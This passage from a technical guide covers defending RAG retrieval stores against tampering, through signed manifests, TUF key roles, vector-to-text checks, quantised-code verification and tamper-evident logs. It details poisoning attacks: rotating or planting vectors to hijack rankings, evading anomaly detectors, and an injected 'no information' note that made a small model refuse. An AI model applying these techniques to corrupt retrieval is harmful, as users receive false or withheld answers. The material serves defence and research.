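*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format lists the hash of every file and covers the list with one signature, stored separately from the files. The list can include datasets as well as model weights, so a deployer could use the format today for a frozen fine-tuning file. It is less convenient for a live retrieval store, whose chunks are database rows rather than files, though the defender could export the Merkle root to a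 file and sign that.

With Sigstore, a company doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a training program that proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature then go into a log. An intruder who controls the training program can still obtain a certificate in its name, but a company that watches the log may notice a signature it didn't request. A company that doesn't want to publish anything about its internal data can run a private version of Sigstore.

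Atlas, a research prototype unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, comes closest to the full procedure. It hashes all inputs and outputs of a processing step and signs a record of the step that includes the hashes of earlier records. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can produce signed evidence of which software it loaded. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two models, one of them a re-ranker for search results, and found that it increased training time by less than 8%. The tests were preliminary, and support for graphics processors was still limited. Atlas also relies on the organisations running the log and the checks being honest and secure, so an intruder with administrator access to both could defeat it.

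A deployer who wants these checks will probably have to add them. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used vector stores and found that none had built-in provenance records for its vectors. Wanger's own VectorPin would add such records by signing each vector together with a hash of its text.

### When the intruder can reach the signer

The usual first step in protecting a private key is to keep it in separate hardware that signs data on request and never reveals it. This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but doesn't stop them from using the hardware to sign data.

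In 2008, an attacker got into a machine that Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, used for signing software. The attacker obtained valid signatures on several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed that the signing key was safe, because extracting it from the custom hardware required physical access. But customers' computers had no secure way to learn that they should reject the signed packages. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), who recount the case in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to stealing the key.

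Separate hardware can still help expose misuse if it counts the signatures it makes. If a company signs one root a night and the hardware reports 31 signatures in a 30-day month, the company has an extra signature to investigate.

An intruder may not need access to the signing machine. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inside SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, added a backdoor to its Orion product while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual, and thousands of customers installed them. Customers' computers could check the signatures and find nothing wrong, because SolarWinds really had signed the files.

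The same could happen to a retrieval store if an intruder controls the ingestion software, since the signer would see only an ordinary nightly update. One defence is to have a second machine, run by different administrators, split the signed source files with the same program and compute its own root. The signer approves the update only if the two roots match. This works for text because splitting can give the same result every time, but it works less well for metadata written by a language model, which may word it differently on each run.

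### Dividing the power to sign

A threshold scheme requires at least $t$ signatures from a group of $n$ keys, such as two out of three. An intruder who steals fewer than $t$ keys can't approve anything. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year. A single key would then fail 5% of the time, but a two-out-of-three scheme would fail only about 0.7% of the time:

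$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.007$$

The benefit disappears if all three keys are on one server, because an intruder who breaks into it gets them all. Samuel and colleagues recommend storing keys on separate systems with different passwords, and warn that a small organisation with too many keys will tend to keep them together. The approvers also need independent sources of information. If both use the same dashboard to check that tonight's update contains 12 new chunks and no deletions, an intruder who controls the dashboard can deceive them both.

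Samuel and colleagues built these ideas into The Update Framework (TUF), which distributes software updates and assumes that an attacker will eventually steal some of the keys. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. For a retrieval store, they could work like this:

- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline and come out only when the list changes.
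- The targets role approves the content, for example by signing the Merkle root of the chunks.
- The snapshot role states which versions belong together, so that an intruder can't combine today's chunks with last month's system prompt.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement at frequent intervals, confirming which snapshot is the latest. It runs automatically, so its key has to be online.

The 2010 paper works out what an attacker gains from each role, assuming that they hold enough of its keys to meet the threshold and can also control what the checking program receives. (The paper calls the snapshot role "release".)

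| Roles the attacker controls | Malicious content accepted | Old content kept in use | Mismatched versions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot only, or targets only | No | No | No |
| Timestamp only | No | Until another role's signed file expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
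| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, the protection may be weaker than the table shows. Many organisations would also automate the snapshot role and keep both online keys on one server. An intruder on that server would then need only the targets keys to approve malicious content. The current TUF specification therefore says to keep all keys offline except those for the timestamp role and for an optional list of download servers. A company that updates its store many times a day may find this hard to do, because somebody has to fetch an offline key for each update.

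Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, describe a design for retrieval stores on devices that work without a network connection. Updates arrive as signed packs of text and vectors. One key is enough to add chunks, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. In their tests, the full set of checks rejected all twelve attacks on the structure of the updates.

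The single key for additions is still a weak point. The CorruptRAG experiments showed that one new passage claiming to hold the latest figures can often override the genuine ones, so an intruder with that key may never need to edit an existing one. TUF partly addresses this through delegation, which lets the targets role give another key authority over only part of the collection. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF with Python's public software library, they gave each of more than 8,000 packages its own delegated role. A company could let each department sign its own documents and require two signatures for bank details and approval limits. The retrieval software must also check that the department that signed a passage has authority over the question. Otherwise, a passage about bank details with a valid signature from the marketing department could still reach the model.

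### Replacing keys and refusing old versions

Every program that trusts a stolen key needs a reliable way to stop trusting it. Fedora, a Linux project connected with Red Hat, lacked one in August 2008, when an intruder got into the server that held its signing key. Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

In TUF, the defender replaces any other role's key by using the root keys to sign a new list of trusted keys without it. To replace the root keys themselves, the defender signs the new list with at least the required number, or threshold, of both old and new root keys. Each list's version number is one higher than the last, so a program that has been offline for a year can follow the changes in order. If an intruder steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, the defender has to deliver new ones by another trusted route.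 According to the specification, safe recovery from that point is nearly impossible.

After a signing key is stolen, the defender needs independent evidence of which signatures were made before the theft, such as entries in a log that the intruder couldn't change. The date inside a signed file doesn't help, because a thief with the key can sign a file with any date.

Even without a key, an intruder can restore an old version of the store along with its old signed root, and all the signatures will be valid. The restored version might contain last year's prices or a false passage the company has since removed. To prevent this rollback, the checking program records the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. That number must be stored where the intruder can't reset it.

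An intruder could also withhold new versions. TUF gives every signed file an expiry date, so if the defender sets a short expiry time, a program that stops receiving fresh timestamps will detect this within a day or two. Because of rollback protection, a company that restores a clean copy from March has to publish it under a new, higher version number, or its own software will reject it.

### Official advice and research

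Governments have started to treat this as a separate security problem. CISA's *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency published in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers data from development through to operation, so it applies to live retrieval stores as well as training data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), in its summary of the guidance, lists the three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives that happens without an attack. The guidance recommends controls for four phases of a system's life.

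Little research on RAG deals with signing data or recording its origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 135 works published up to 30 April 2026 in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of the 64 works mainly about attacks, 42 described attacks that start by poisoning the stored knowledge, but only four of the 56 works mainly about defences focused mainly on the integrity of that knowledge. Two of those four, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal with provenance, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Most of the other defences filter search results, limit their effect on the model or protect confidential data.

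The count probably exaggerates the gap. Xu and colleagues gave each work one main category and chose 132 of the works from 552 eligible ones by expert judgement. Their search also required a RAG term in the title or abstract, so it would have missed general tools that a deployer can adapt, such as Sigstore and TUF. *VectorSmuggle* and *Signed but Steerable* came out after the cut-off. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that many of the filters it covers can miss newer attacks, because the filters look for text that seems out of place and these attacks use fluent passages that fit in with the rest of the store. Provenance checks don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on how a passage reads.

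### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature doesn't show that the content was true or harmless when somebody approved it. An analyst can sign a report that contains an honest mistake, and a reviewer can approve a purchased dataset without noticing 50 poisoned examples. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found in earlier work that a poisoned pack with valid signatures passed every check.

The risk is greatest when a company signs its data for the first time. If an intruder has been inside since spring and the company signs its store in autumn, the signature covers whatever the intruder changed in between. From then on, signature checks will accept the false passages and reject unapproved corrections. Before signing anything, the company should rebuild the chunks from trusted source files or compare the store with a copy older than the break-in.

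A signature doesn't show that the parts of a signed item match. A publisher can validly sign a harmless passage together with the vector for a different text.

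## Checking that stored vectors match their text

In the chunk B example above, an intruder changed what a search returned by overwriting one vector, without altering any text. A signature won't reveal this if the vector was already wrong when the organisation signed it, so a defender also has to check that each vector matches its text. This is harder than comparing hashes, because computing a vector twice from the same text often gives slightly different last digits, even without tampering.

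### Moving one vector or planting thousands

Suppose a company's store holds its current expenses policy and the one from 2023. An intruder can make the system quote the old spending limit by moving the old policy's vector closer to the vectors of questions about spending limits. The answer would cite a genuine company document, and anyone who opened it would find the quoted figure there.

To plant a vector close to users' questions, the intruder has to know roughly what people ask, which they can learn from the logs. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need this knowledge. The researchers found that the region around the average of all the stored vectors is almost empty, and that a vector placed there is closer to many questions than the genuine vectors are. When they added about 1% more vectors at that average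 point, the planted vectors appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results. Sorting the store into clusters and planting vectors at the centre of each raised this to about 80%.

However, 1% of a store of 4 million chunks is 40,000 new records, which a comparison with the signed inventory would expose immediately. An intruder could instead overwrite 40,000 existing vectors, but searches on those chunks' subjects would then no longer return them, and users might notice. Changing a single vector would be much harder to notice than either of these attacks.

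### What vector databases check

Vector databases offer little help with either attack. Wanger's survey covered Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. According to the vendors' documentation in May 2026, none had a built-in check that stored vectors were intact, and none screened new vectors for anything unusual. Most could control who logged in and encrypt connections, and several could log access. An access log may show that an account wrote to a record, but not whether the new vector matched its text.

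Wanger's explanation is that vendors designed these products for search and recommendation, where the vectors were rarely confidential and nobody expected attacks on their integrity. The survey covers only built-in features, and operators can add their own checks.

### Looking for unusual vectors

One such check is a statistical detector, which is trained on an organisation's normal vectors and flags any that don't fit the pattern. Wanger tested two common types, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM, on the vectors of 68 passages from made-up business documents. Wanger trained the detectors on 27 clean vectors, then scored the other 41 before and after altering them.

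The results below use AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered vector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the vectors | Cosine with the original | AUC, Isolation Forest | AUC, One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| Light random noise | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
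| Twice as much noise | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| The same shift added to every vector | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Noise and shifts move the vectors away from where clean ones normally lie. A rotation turns them all by the same small amount, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so there is almost no signal for the detectors to pick up. Wanger repeated the rotation test with four other embedding models, and with one of those models on two public collections totalling more than 26,000 chunks. The AUC stayed between 0.496 and 0.508.

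Larger rotations were easier to catch. On a collection of medical texts, One-Class SVM scored at least 0.99 once the rotations had lowered the cosine with the original to about 0.75. But an attacker who knows the detector can evade it much more effectively. In a separate test, Wanger used knowledge of the One-Class SVM to adjust the altered vectors until both detectors scored them more normal than the clean ones, while keeping their cosine with the originals at 0.999.

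These tests were about smuggling data out of a company by hiding it in vectors, so Wanger altered vectors in batches. An intruder who wants to change an answer may alter only one vector, and it needn't look unusual. They could copy the vector of a genuine chunk on the target subject and attach it to a different passage. The detectors examine vectors without their text, so they can't detect the mismatch.

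Defenders can also look for chunks that turn up in search results too often. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that runs thousands of sample queries and flags items that appear in an abnormal number of results. They planted ten such items in a collection of about 5,000 images. The scanner ranked nine of them among its ten most suspicious items and all ten among its top twenty.

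The scanner did worse when the planted items targeted a single subject. In one test, 15 harmless items that were popular across all subjects filled the top places, and the scanner missed every planted item. It found them all when Habler and colleagues restricted the queries to the targeted subject, so a defender should scan each important subject separately. Even then, a vector altered to be retrieved for one particular question would appear in few other results, so the scanner would probably miss it. Habler and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner.

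### Signing each vector with its text

Wanger's VectorPin creates a signed record, called a pin, as soon as the embedding model produces a vector. The pin contains a hash of the text, a hash of the vector's exact bytes, the name of the embedding model and the time. If an intruder later changes the vector, its hash no longer matches the pin. This check doesn't depend on whether the vector looks normal, so it catches even rotations too small for a detector to pick up.

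Checking the signature alone is quick, but it shows only that a trusted key signed some vector. To detect tampering, a program must also hash the vector now in the database and compare the result with the pin. It should also treat a missing pin as a failure, since an intruder with write access can delete pins.

| What the intruder does | Result of a full check |
|---|---|
| Changes the vector after signing | Detected |
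| Changes the text after signing | Detected |
| Signs a new pin with their own key | Detected, because the checking program doesn't recognise the key |
| Copies a text, its vector and its pin to another record | Detected only if the pin includes the record's identifier, which is optional |
| Edits the document before the model embeds it | Not detected |
| Gets the ingestion software to sign the wrong vector | Not detected |
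| Signs with a stolen key | Not detected |

The last three attacks succeed because VectorPin only shows that a vector hasn't changed since signing. An intruder who controls the ingestion software can get a valid pin for the expenses policy's text and any vector they like. An intruder can also restore an old text, vector and pin together, unless the defender includes the pins in the signed Merkle tree.

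Compression is also a problem because VectorPin hashes the full-precision numbers, while many databases store compressed vectors to save memory. When Wanger read vectors back from FAISS under heavy compression, their cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.76 to 0.88 even without an attack, so they could never match a hash of the original. Qdrant kept and returned the originals but searched compressed copies. If an intruder found a way to change only the compressed copy, a pin check on the original would miss it.

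VectorPin is also still in early development. ThirdKey, Wanger's company, labels the software alpha, meaning an early test release, in the *vectorpin 0.2.0* notes. Its documentation describes a second version of the format that is incompatible with the first.

### Why a tolerance gives the intruder room

If the signer itself may be compromised, the defender can recompute each vector from its text and compare it with the stored one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that repeating a computation on different hardware, or in batches of a different size, changed the numbers slightly, because computers round intermediate results and may add numbers in a different order. A check requiring exact equality would therefore reject unaltered vectors. The obvious solution is to accept a stored vector if its cosine with the recomputed one is at least some tolerance $\tau$, such as 0.999.

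A cosine threshold of $\tau$ close to 1 allows an angle of up to about $\sqrt{2(1-\tau)}$ radians between two vectors. A threshold of 0.999 therefore allows 0.045 radians, or 2.56°, and search results often depend on smaller differences than that.

Suppose the right chunk for a question is at an angle $\theta_g$ from the question's vector, and its closest competitor is at a larger angle $\theta_c$. The gap between them is the margin:

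$$m=\theta_c-\theta_g$$

The check lets an intruder turn the competitor's vector by up to $\alpha=\arccos\tau$. Turning it straight towards the question is the best use of that freedom, and it reduces the competitor's angle to $\theta_c-\alpha$. The competitor then ranks first if

$$\theta_c-\alpha<\theta_g,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad m<\arccos\tau.$$

The share of questions an intruder could hijack is therefore the share whose margin is below $\arccos\tau$. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law.

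Suppose a user asks about the current spending limit. The current policy's vector is 40° from the question's vector and the 2023 policy's is 42° from it, a margin of 2°. Their scores are 0.766 and 0.743. With a tolerance of 0.999, the intruder can turn the 2023 policy's vector by up to 2.56° and still pass the check. That brings it to 39.44° from the question, where it scores 0.772 and ranks first. With a tolerance of 0.9999, the intruder can turn it by only 0.81°, to 41.19°. It then scores 0.753, so the current policy stays first.

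An intruder who can also turn the right chunk's vector away from the question succeeds whenever the margin is below $2\alpha$.

### How many questions are exposed

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using a store of 950 passages and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The middle columns show results for an intruder who knows the exact question, and the last column for one who knows only other questions about the same passage.

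| Tolerance (cosine) | Angle allowed | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM | Exposed, BGE-M3, exact question unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% |

The 0.04° in the top row is the largest difference measured between ordinary computations on two types of processor. The 25.31° in the bottom row comes from running MiniLM on a small computer in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but much less precise. A tolerance of 0.904 accepted nearly all the honest vectors produced that way. The same error was not measured for BGE-M3, so its figures in that row only show what such a loose tolerance would allow.

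The percentages cover only questions for which the right passage ranked first before any tampering. For BGE-M3, these were 78% of the answerable questions, so the 24.6% is about 19% of all answerable questions. Each question is also a separate calculation, so one set of altered vectors would not necessarily hijack every exposed question at once.

At very tight tolerances, some of the exposure is harmless. In four other public collections, up to 5.5% of questions were exposed at 0.04°, mostly because the collections contained exact duplicates, and swapping a document for an identical copy changes nothing. Without the duplicates, at most 1.2% of questions were exposed.

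The law also suggests that the rotations Wanger's detectors missed are large enough to change search results. The rotated vectors had a cosine of 1.000 with the originals to three decimal places, which allows an angle of up to 1.8°. An intruder who aimed a rotation of that size at a known question could change the top result for somewhere between 2% and 25% of these BGE-M3 questions.

A company can calculate its own exposure without staging an attack. It takes real questions from its logs, uses vectors it has recomputed to measure the gap between the best and second-best chunks for each question, and counts how many gaps are smaller than the angle it plans to allow. Stores full of near-identical contracts or successive versions of a policy will probably be highly exposed, because their chunks are close together.

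### Compressed vectors

Compression makes the tolerance problem much worse because the database stores codes that give only an approximation of the original vector. Scalar quantisation rounds each number in the vector to one of a fixed set of levels. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a shared list, called a codebook. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

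A check that compares this approximation with a recomputed vector must allow for compression error. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance at the largest error they saw in untampered data, so that the check would raise no false alarms. They then applied the margin law. The ranges cover five collections and two embedding models.

| Storage format | Bits per number | Largest honest error | Exposed questions |
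|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| Scalar quantisation, 8-bit | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| Scalar quantisation, 4-bit | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

A company willing to investigate some false alarms could tighten the tolerance, but with product quantisation the tolerance would have to be far tighter to help.

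They also attacked a real FAISS index of 57,638 financial documents, stored with product quantisation. For each of 60 randomly chosen questions, they picked an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th. They changed its codes to raise its score, then undid the least useful changes until it passed the check. All 60 altered documents passed, and 15 (25%) reached first place. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 37%.

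This is much lower than the 100% in the table because the document in the FAISS attack started further down the ranking and its codes had to come from the codebook. The margin law applies to the closest competitor and assumes the intruder can turn that competitor's vector freely. The FAISS attack also used a simple search for good codes, so a more careful search might succeed more often.

### From a changed ranking to a wrong answer

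A hijacked ranking matters only if it changes the answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether it does, running the language model Qwen2.5-3B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. They asked 100 questions that the store could answer. For each question, they added a note saying that the collection didn't contain the requested information, and gave it a vector as close to the question's as the check would allow. The system put the three best matches in the prompt.

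| Check on the vectors | Note reached the prompt | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Tolerance of 0.999 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Tolerance of 0.904 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With the loose tolerance, correct answers fell by almost half, mainly because the model refused to answer. The tight tolerance worked well here, even though it left about a quarter of questions exposed in the earlier calculation. The note was unrelated to the questions, so the vector computed from its text was far from all of them, and turning it by 2.56° didn't bring it close enough. The vector for an old version of a policy starts much closer to questions about that policy, so a tight tolerance protects well against unrelated text but much less well against a plausible substitute.

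The experiment used one small model and a note that amounted to an instruction to give up. A larger model might have ignored the note when the right passage was beside it.

### Comparing codes instead of vectors

The solution that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose for compressed stores is to compare the codes themselves. Rounding noise is tiny compared with the steps between codes, so an honest recomputation nearly always produces the same code. The check works like this:

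1. The checking program takes the chunk's text and recomputes its vector with a trusted copy of the embedding model.
2. It compresses the vector with a trusted copy of the codebook or rounding levels, which gives its own code for each entry.
3. It marks an entry as ambiguous if its own value is so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding noise could have tipped it either way.
4. It accepts the stored vector only if every entry matches its own code, or is ambiguous and matches the code on the other side of the boundary.
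5. It overwrites the accepted vector's codes with its own, and reports any vector that fails.

Suppose the boundary between codes 41 and 42 is at 0.05. The checking program computes 0.0500001, which gives code 42, but the database holds 41. If the program treats anything within 0.0000003 of a boundary as ambiguous, it accepts the 41 as a rounding difference and replaces it with 42. If the database held 57, rounding could not explain the difference, and the program would reject the vector.

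The overwriting in step 5 ensures that search uses only codes that the defender computed. Without it, an intruder could still choose whichever code suited them at every ambiguous entry. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated that this would expose at most 0.16% of the SQuAD questions when the ambiguous zone was no wider than necessary. The method caught all 60 altered documents in the FAISS test.

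Overwriting every stored vector with a newly computed one, without comparing the two first, would protect the search results just as well, but nobody would learn that an intruder had been changing vectors.

The comparison raised no false alarms in the samples tested on three platforms, once the width of the ambiguous zone had been set. Heavier compression increased the share of genuine vectors that matched exactly, without any allowance for rounding, from 91% to 99% with 8-bit scalar quantisation to at least 99.995% with product quantisation. A company would have to measure the right width for its own hardware, and again whenever it changed its embedding model or software.

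For uncompressed vectors, the simplest remedy is to recompute them all and search with the new ones. Checking that the stored vectors exactly match recomputed ones would work only if recomputation reproduced every bit, and none of the standard setups Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested did so across different batch sizes and processors.

### What the check costs and assumes

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the embedding model again. On the graphics processor of an Apple M2 laptop, MiniLM took 106 seconds to embed the 57,638 financial documents, while the larger BGE-M3 took 462 seconds to embed 5,000. At those rates, a store of 4 million similar passages would take about two hours with MiniLM and more than four days with BGE-M3. A company with server hardware could do it much faster. It could also check new chunks as they arrive and the whole store less often.

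Small devices have less spare computing power. The Raspberry Pi recomputed the vectors for 1,745 passages with MiniLM in 73 seconds, but checking eight passages a second slowed the language model by 23% to 31% while it was answering. It would be better to run the check when nobody is using the device.

Checking a random sample takes less computation than checking every vector, but it is unlikely to catch an intruder who changes only a few. If one vector in the store is wrong, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it.

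The check also relies on several things that an intruder might be able to reach:

- **The embedding model and its settings.** The checking program needs its own trusted copies, including details such as where the model cuts off long passages. A company that uses a hosted embedding service would first have to find out how closely repeated requests agree.
- **The codebook.** If an intruder supplies it, a matching code proves nothing, so it should come from someone other than the party whose codes the program is checking.
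- **The text.** The check shows that a vector matches its text, so a false passage with an honest vector passes.
- **The period after the check.** An intruder can change a vector again as soon as the program has moved on. Signing the verified codes, and checking that signature at retrieval, covers the time until the next full pass.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's company sells software in this area, although they have published their code and data. They tested two embedding models on English text, using only simple indexes that compare a question with every vector. Large stores usually search through a graph that links neighbouring vectors, and an intruder who cuts the links to a chunk can hide it even if its codes are correct. This method can't check those links because the text alone doesn't determine them, but a defender can rebuild the graph from the verified codes.

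## Keeping logs that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite

Signatures and vector checks can reveal that somebody changed an item, but not who did it, when, or which answers relied on the change. Investigators need logs for that, and an intruder with enough access may edit the logs too. A defender usually can't stop someone with administrator access to a machine from altering its files, but a tamper-evident log lets the defender detect later edits and deletions. It works only if the defender keeps at least one piece of information where the intruder can't change it.

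### What to record

To investigate tampering, a defender needs an entry for:

- every write to the retrieval store, agent memory or training files, with the account, the time and the item's hash before and after
- every answer, with the versions of the system prompt and the model, and the hash of each chunk the search returned
- every training run, with the hashes of the examples, the selection script and the resulting model

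The log needs each chunk's hash because the chunk's identifier stays the same when someone edits the text. If an intruder changes chunk 812 at 2:14 and restores it at 2:31, only the hash shows which version an answer used between those times. A hash that matches no logged write also shows that somebody changed the chunk without leaving an entry.

An existing design for AI agents covers much of this list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that saves eight fields for each action, including the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran, any human approval, and the retrieved sources with their hashes. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

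Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks on the agent's actions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a lookup by field returned just that one. A mature log-search product would probably have done better than the plain text search.

### What a hash chain catches

Suppose an intruder takes over an account called loader-2, changes a spending limit in chunk 812 and later restores the original text. The log then has five entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to two characters.

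| Entry | Event | Hash when written | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loader-1 adds chunk 812 | 4f | 4f |
| 2 | An answer uses chunk 812 | b2 | b2 |
| 3 | loader-2 changes the limit in chunk 812 | 91 | d6 |
| 4 | An answer uses the altered chunk | 0c | 3e |
| 5 | loader-2 restores the original text | e8 | 77 |

In a plain log, the intruder can replace "loader-2" with the name of an ordinary editor, and nothing will look wrong. A hash chain makes this harder by including each entry's hash in the next entry:

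$$h_i=H(\text{entry}_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

If the intruder changes only entry 3, its hash becomes d6. Entry 4 still contains 91, so a program that checks the chain finds the break. But no later entry contains the hash of entry 5, so the intruder can change that one without being detected. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Checking the chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the positions, but not at the one at the end of the log.

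An administrator can alter the log without breaking the chain. After changing entry 3, they recompute the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, which produces the valid chain in the last column of the table. They can also delete entries 3 to 5. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log cut off after entry 2 looks like a log in which nothing more has happened. The paper acknowledges that the chain in its screening software detects accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

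### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, found a cheap way to protect the entries that a machine writes before an intruder captures it. The machine attaches a message authentication code to each entry. This is a value that nobody can compute without a secret key. After each entry, the machine uses a one-way function to derive the next key and erases the old one:

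$$K_{j+1}=H(K_j)$$

Anyone who has $K_3$ can compute $K_4$ but cannot work backwards to $K_2$. A separate trusted machine keeps the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every entry.

Suppose the intruder takes control of the logging machine just before entry 3. The machine has already erased $K_1$ and $K_2$, so the intruder can't alter the first two entries. They also can't cut the log back to entry 1 and continue from there, because a new second entry would need $K_2$. But $K_3$ is still on the machine, so they can use it to compute $K_4$ and $K_5$ and write whatever they like as entries 3 to 5.

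The scheme may therefore preserve evidence of how the intruder got in, but not of what they did to chunk 812 afterwards. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey himself warned that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them. If the intruder had a database password but no access to the logging machine, that machine would still record all five events correctly.

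Checking an entry is also slow because the trusted machine has to derive every earlier key first. The work grows in proportion to the length of the log, as Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) note in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The most useful addition to a hash chain is to have the logging machine regularly send the number of entries and the latest hash, called the head, to someone the intruder can't reach. If an outside auditor holds "5 entries, e8", they can detect the rewritten log because its head is 77, and the shortened log because it has only two entries.

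The auditor's copy protects only the entries logged before it was sent. If the last message was "2 entries, b2" and the next one is due in the morning, the intruder can rewrite entries 3 to 5 overnight, and the auditor will accept the false head. Sending the head more often shortens the time available for such changes.

Agent Flight Recorder normally sends a hash after every 100 events, so an agent that performs one action a second has a window of 100 seconds. It publishes the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures depend on fees and exchange rates, which change constantly.

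Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public ledger mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. A timestamping service, a customer, or a separate cloud account with different administrators and passwords could hold the chain's latest hash instead. A second server under the same administrators adds little. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log inside the operator's own trust domain still requires readers to trust the operator, and they would then also be trusting any intruder with the operator's access.

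A head hash is only 32 bytes long, and the defender can't use it to recover a deleted entry. If the intruder destroys the log, the auditor can prove that it once had five entries but not what they contained. The defender therefore also needs a copy of the entries on another machine, ideally in storage that blocks changes until a set date.

### Checking a log without reading all of it

With a simple chain, the auditor has to go through every entry to confirm that a new head continues from an old one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a faster method for cases where the logger itself may be dishonest. It uses a history tree, which is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. Auditors regularly challenge the logger to prove that individual entries are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with its earlier state. Certificate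 Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It works like the proof for a single chunk in a signed store. A consistency proof shows that the current log still begins with every entry from an older version.

Suppose the auditor recorded the root after three entries, and the logger now presents a root for five. If $l_i$ is the hash of entry $i$ and $h_{12}=H(l_1\,\|\,l_2)$, the two roots are

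$$R_3=H(h_{12}\,\|\,l_3)$$

$$R_5=H\big(H(h_{12}\,\|\,H(l_3\,\|\,l_4))\,\|\,l_5\big)$$

The logger supplies $h_{12}$, $l_3$, $l_4$ and $l_5$. The auditor rebuilds the old root $R_3$ from the first two and the new root $R_5$ from all four. If both results match, the first three entries haven't changed. An intruder who altered entry 3 would need one value of $l_3$ that fits both roots, and nobody knows how to find such a value if the hash function is sound.

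Four hashes for five entries saves almost nothing, but as with the signed store, proofs stay short even when the log is very long. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) says that Crosby and Wallach needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Their own slides report more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, on hardware that is now 17 years old.

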